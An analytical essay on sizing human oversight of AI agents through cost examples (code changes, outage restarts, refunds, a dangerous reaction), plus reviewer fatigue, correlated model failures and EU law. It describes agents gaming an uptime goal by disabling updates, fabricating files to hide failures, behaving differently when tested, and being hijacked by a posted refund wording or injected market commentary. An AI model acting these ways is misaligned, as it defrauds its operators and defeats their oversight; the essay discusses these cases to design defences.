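Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a week to a company's software, and one in 50 contains a fault that the automated tests miss. That makes four faults a week. Each costs £100 to fix before the software goes to customers and £1,000 afterwards. A programmer's time costs £60 an hour.

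Reading every change, at ten minutes each, costs £2,000 a week. If the reader finds half of the faults, the company saves only £1,800. A day of testing the week's finished release costs £480 and saves the same £1,800 if it also finds half of the faults. The company should therefore let the agent change the shared code within limits, audit a few changes at random, and require human approval for each release, which can easily wait a day.

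Overwriting the repository's history is hard to reverse, and the agent rarely needs to do it, so the company should withhold that permission altogether. The company therefore needs three different arrangements for tasks within the same stable repository.

### An agent that responds to cloud outages

A retailer loses £500 for every minute its website is down. The engineer on call needs 30 minutes on average to respond and fix the fault, so an outage costs £15,000. An agent can restart a server within two minutes, which ends the outage 70% of the time. When it picks the wrong server, it adds five minutes to the engineer's work. The average outage then lasts:

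0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 35 = 11.9 minutes

That costs about £6,000. The agent would be worth using even if it picked the right server only 16% of the time. The retailer can let it restart up to one in ten servers per outage without approval, and call the engineer at the same time.

Switching to the backup database is riskier. The backup runs a few minutes behind, so an unnecessary switch permanently loses orders worth £200,000. If the agent switches wrongly in one outage in ten, letting it decide costs £20,000 per outage on average. Waiting for an engineer who always decides correctly costs £15,000, so requiring approval is slightly better. Keeping an engineer at a desk during busy hours might cut the wait to ten minutes and its cost to £5,000.

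Restarts also need less evidence than database switches. With 20 outages a year, a 70% success rate means 14 successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Even the low end is far above 16%, so one year of data is enough to justify the restarts. If 2 of 20 database switches were wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%, which is too uncertain to justify letting the agent make them.

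A third task, returning the website to an earlier version, suits live monitoring. If the agent moves 5% of visitors to the old version each minute, and an engineer on shift needs six minutes to notice a problem and stop it, a mistake reaches 30% of visitors instead of all of them. The task needs a different arrangement at night, when nobody is on shift.

The agent's goal also needs limits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an agent told to maximise the time a system is running might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The website would then have fewer recorded outages but be easier to attack.

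### Slowing down an agent that issues refunds

An online shop gets 500 refund requests a day, averaging £40 each. Its agent wrongly grants one in 100, which costs £200 a day. Checking every request would take staff 25 hours a day, at three minutes each, and cost £500. On these figures, the shop should not check every request.

Suppose someone discovers a wording that makes a shop's AI agent refund goods nobody bought, and posts it online at midnight. False requests arrive at 5,000 an hour, and by the time staff come in at 8 a.m., the shop has paid out £1.6 million. The environment had been calm for months, and no earlier result would have predicted this.

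The shop can prevent most of that loss by delaying refund payments. The agent still answers customers at once, but the payments leave at noon on the next working day. Staff then have four hours to notice the surge and cancel the false refunds. If they miss it, the loss is limited by a daily cap of £30,000, set above normal daily refunds of £20,000. Honest customers wait a day longer for their money, and some may wait longer still if the cap is reached on the day of an attack. Refunds over £200 are rare enough for a person to approve each one.

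The payment system, rather than the agent's instructions, should enforce the cap. It should also check the agent's permission for every refund. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. The agent still relies on permissions that the organisation checked only at start-up, and the attacker eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

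### A reaction that should not go ahead

A chemical company wants an agent to control a new, faster reaction. Every batch heats up differently, so conventional controllers have failed. Once a batch starts to overheat, it can explode within 20 seconds. No emergency cooling works that quickly, and an operator needs two minutes to respond. In simulations, the agent lets one batch in 5,000 overheat.

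At ten batches a day, the company should expect an explosion about every 16 months. Approval and monitoring would both come too late, and there is no safe state once overheating starts. If the company would tolerate one explosion in 1,000 years, then by the 3/n calculation it would have to run about 11 million batches without one, which would take 3,000 years. A simulator could run that many batches sooner, but engineers would first have to know that it reproduced overheating accurately.

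This danger exists only if the company starts the reaction, whereas the intruders in the login example would attack anyway. The company should keep using the old, slower process, which its operators can control. If people are too slow for a task, that justifies using a machine only when the task is unavoidable.

### What should bring closer oversight back

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
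| Model | The developer replaces the model behind the refund agent | Treat it as a new agent and start again with narrow limits |
| Tools or permissions | The refund agent can now issue gift cards | Reassess every task that the new tool affects |
| Setting | The shop starts selling in another country | Restore human checks until there are enough new results |
| Results | Staff find 13 wrong refunds in a day instead of the usual five | Tighten the limits and look for a cause |
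| Reviewers | They miss errors planted to test them | Treat the task as unsupervised until their performance recovers |

If wrong refunds are independent, 13 in one day would happen by chance only about once in 500 days, so false alarms would be rare.

Small changes can matter as much as a new model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends version control and independent review for the model, its prompts, its tool definitions and the documents it searches, because a change to any of these spreads to every agent that shares it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a supplier abruptly withdrawing a model can change many businesses' risks at once. A company that has dismissed its reviewers may then have nobody to resume checking its agents' work.

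Rebuilding the record after a change can be faster than building it was. The shop can run last month's 15,000 refund requests through the new model in shadow mode and compare the answers. This works because one refund barely affects the next request. Outages are harder to replay because the agent's first action changes what happens afterwards.

### Speed as an excuse

The time-window test gives companies a reason to make their work faster. A shop that promises refunds within seconds can then say that no person could check them in time. Traders did something similar to one another when their machines made the market too fast for human approval. The temptation is strong because, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes, oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent.

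One defence is to ask who set the deadline. Chemistry determines how fast an overheating reaction runs, but the shop chose what to promise its customers. An organisation that set its own deadline should have to show what harm waiting would do. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a shop that waits may lose customers if its rivals pay instantly. Only a rule that applies to all of them would remove that pressure.

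### When oversight becomes nominal

The procedure also assumes that reviewers stay alert and skilled, which Mitchell and colleagues doubt. If the programmer who approves releases catches only one fault in seven, like Anthropic's paid testers, instead of half, the day of testing saves only about £510 a week and barely covers its cost.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest signs that an organisation can measure. Review times may fall while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may disagree with the agent less often as they tire, or they may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about them may keep a request open longer before approving it. Planted errors are harder to game. It also helps if the person who approves a release isn't the one who needs it to go out on time.

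Agents can also make review harder by concealing their failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents did this, for example by fabricating files. They recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, and sometimes giving the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits it can't do it.

None of this makes approval safe by default. If a reviewer continues to catch few of the agent's mistakes, the organisation should choose an arrangement as though there were no reviewer, which will often mean tighter limits on the agent.

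### Many copies of one model

A company might replace the tired reviewer with a second AI model. Suppose the refund agent wrongly grants one request in 100. If the second model misses a tenth of those mistakes, regardless of how hard the case was, one request in 1,000 still ends in a wrong refund. If it shares the agent's weaknesses and misses half, one in 200 does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in software security, where a model that writes, defends and tests a program may overlook the same kind of flaw at every stage.

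*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often such failures overlap. It repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, but used AI coding agents with various models and three programming languages. Forty-eight versions passed an entry test and then ran on a million random test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many versions used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Versions from different companies' agents often failed on the same cases.

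Having three versions vote still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for over half of all failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases, because at least two of their members shared a fault.

Mixing models may help less as they improve. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. The more capable two models were, the more closely these parts agreed, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. If N models each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average decision is:

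ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N

Adding models shrinks only the second term. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and the researchers estimated the first term at 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half of the variance.

In a simulated market, adding AI traders brought prices closer to true values when the information was accurate. When every agent read commentary claiming the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its displayed value, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tests whether they follow bad instructions. False reports in real markets may be less persuasive, but an attacker could write them the same way.

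As with trading firms, a limit on each agent is not enough. If 1,000 shops use the same refund agent, each with a £30,000 daily cap, one trick could cost them £30 million in a day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends setting limits for the whole group as well as for each agent, and assuming that agents on one base model fail together. No single shop can set a group limit, so the developer, the payment company or a regulator has to do it. The developer can also release a new model to ten shops before the other 990. The pooled record of all 1,000 shops is also weaker evidence than it looks, because as a test for faults in the shared model, they are closer to one trial than to 1,000.

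### Agents with bad aims, and catastrophic risk

Unlike a pressure valve, an AI agent may behave differently when it is being tested. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of this, and also that some AI systems have hidden their capabilities or intentions. An agent whose aims differ from its owner's might process 60,000 refunds perfectly because none of them gave it a chance to pursue those aims. However long that record grew, it would contain no cases showing what the agent does when it has such a chance.

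Calm settings are especially uninformative here because the agent meets few unusual situations. Staged opportunities provide some evidence, but only if the agent can't tell them from real ones. The limits must therefore work even if the agent tries to get around them, which is another reason to put the refund cap in the payment system.

Hidden behaviour also undermines the second step, because an agent that conceals what it is doing can reduce the time window to zero, even in an office where little changes from week to week.

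The industrial comparison is least reliable for catastrophes. Aviation regulators clarified the collision-avoidance rules after the Überlingen accident, but neither learning from accidents nor auditing afterward works if the first accident could kill millions of people. Nobody can collect enough trials to show that such an event is sufficiently rare, and any estimate of its expected harm multiplies a tiny, unknown probability by an enormous loss. Where one failure could be that bad, a record of ordinary work should never be enough to justify removing human approval. If approval would come too late, the agent should not have access to the task.

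Someone defending a power grid could object that refusing to deploy an agent is also dangerous if attackers use agents. This objection is serious, but it is a better argument for a narrow automatic response, such as disconnecting one part of the network, than for giving a general-purpose agent control of the grid.

### Legal duties in late 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making human oversight of AI a general legal duty, but its oversight rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must normally confirm the identification before anyone acts on it.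 Dynamism is presumably part of the context of use, but the article doesn't mention it.

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Compliance has been harder than expected partly because technical standards were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

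The coding agent, the refund agent and an agent that restarts a shop's servers would probably not count as high-risk. The Act lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but the amendment limits "safety component" to systems meant to protect people or property from harm. An agent meant only to improve efficiency falls outside that definition.

*Regulating AI Agents* points out that a provider may leave some oversight measures to the organisation using the system, yet the Act doesn't clearly require that organisation to carry them out, even for high-risk systems. The Act does require it to assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. Article 14 also sets no response time, unlike the 30-minute rule for nuclear plants. Even a well-trained supervisor with a stop button might need ten minutes to stop an agent that does its damage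 within a minute.

Official security advice is stricter, although it isn't binding. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would allow most of the repository work and perhaps small refunds. It would probably rule out letting an agent restart a live website's servers, even where the arithmetic supports it.
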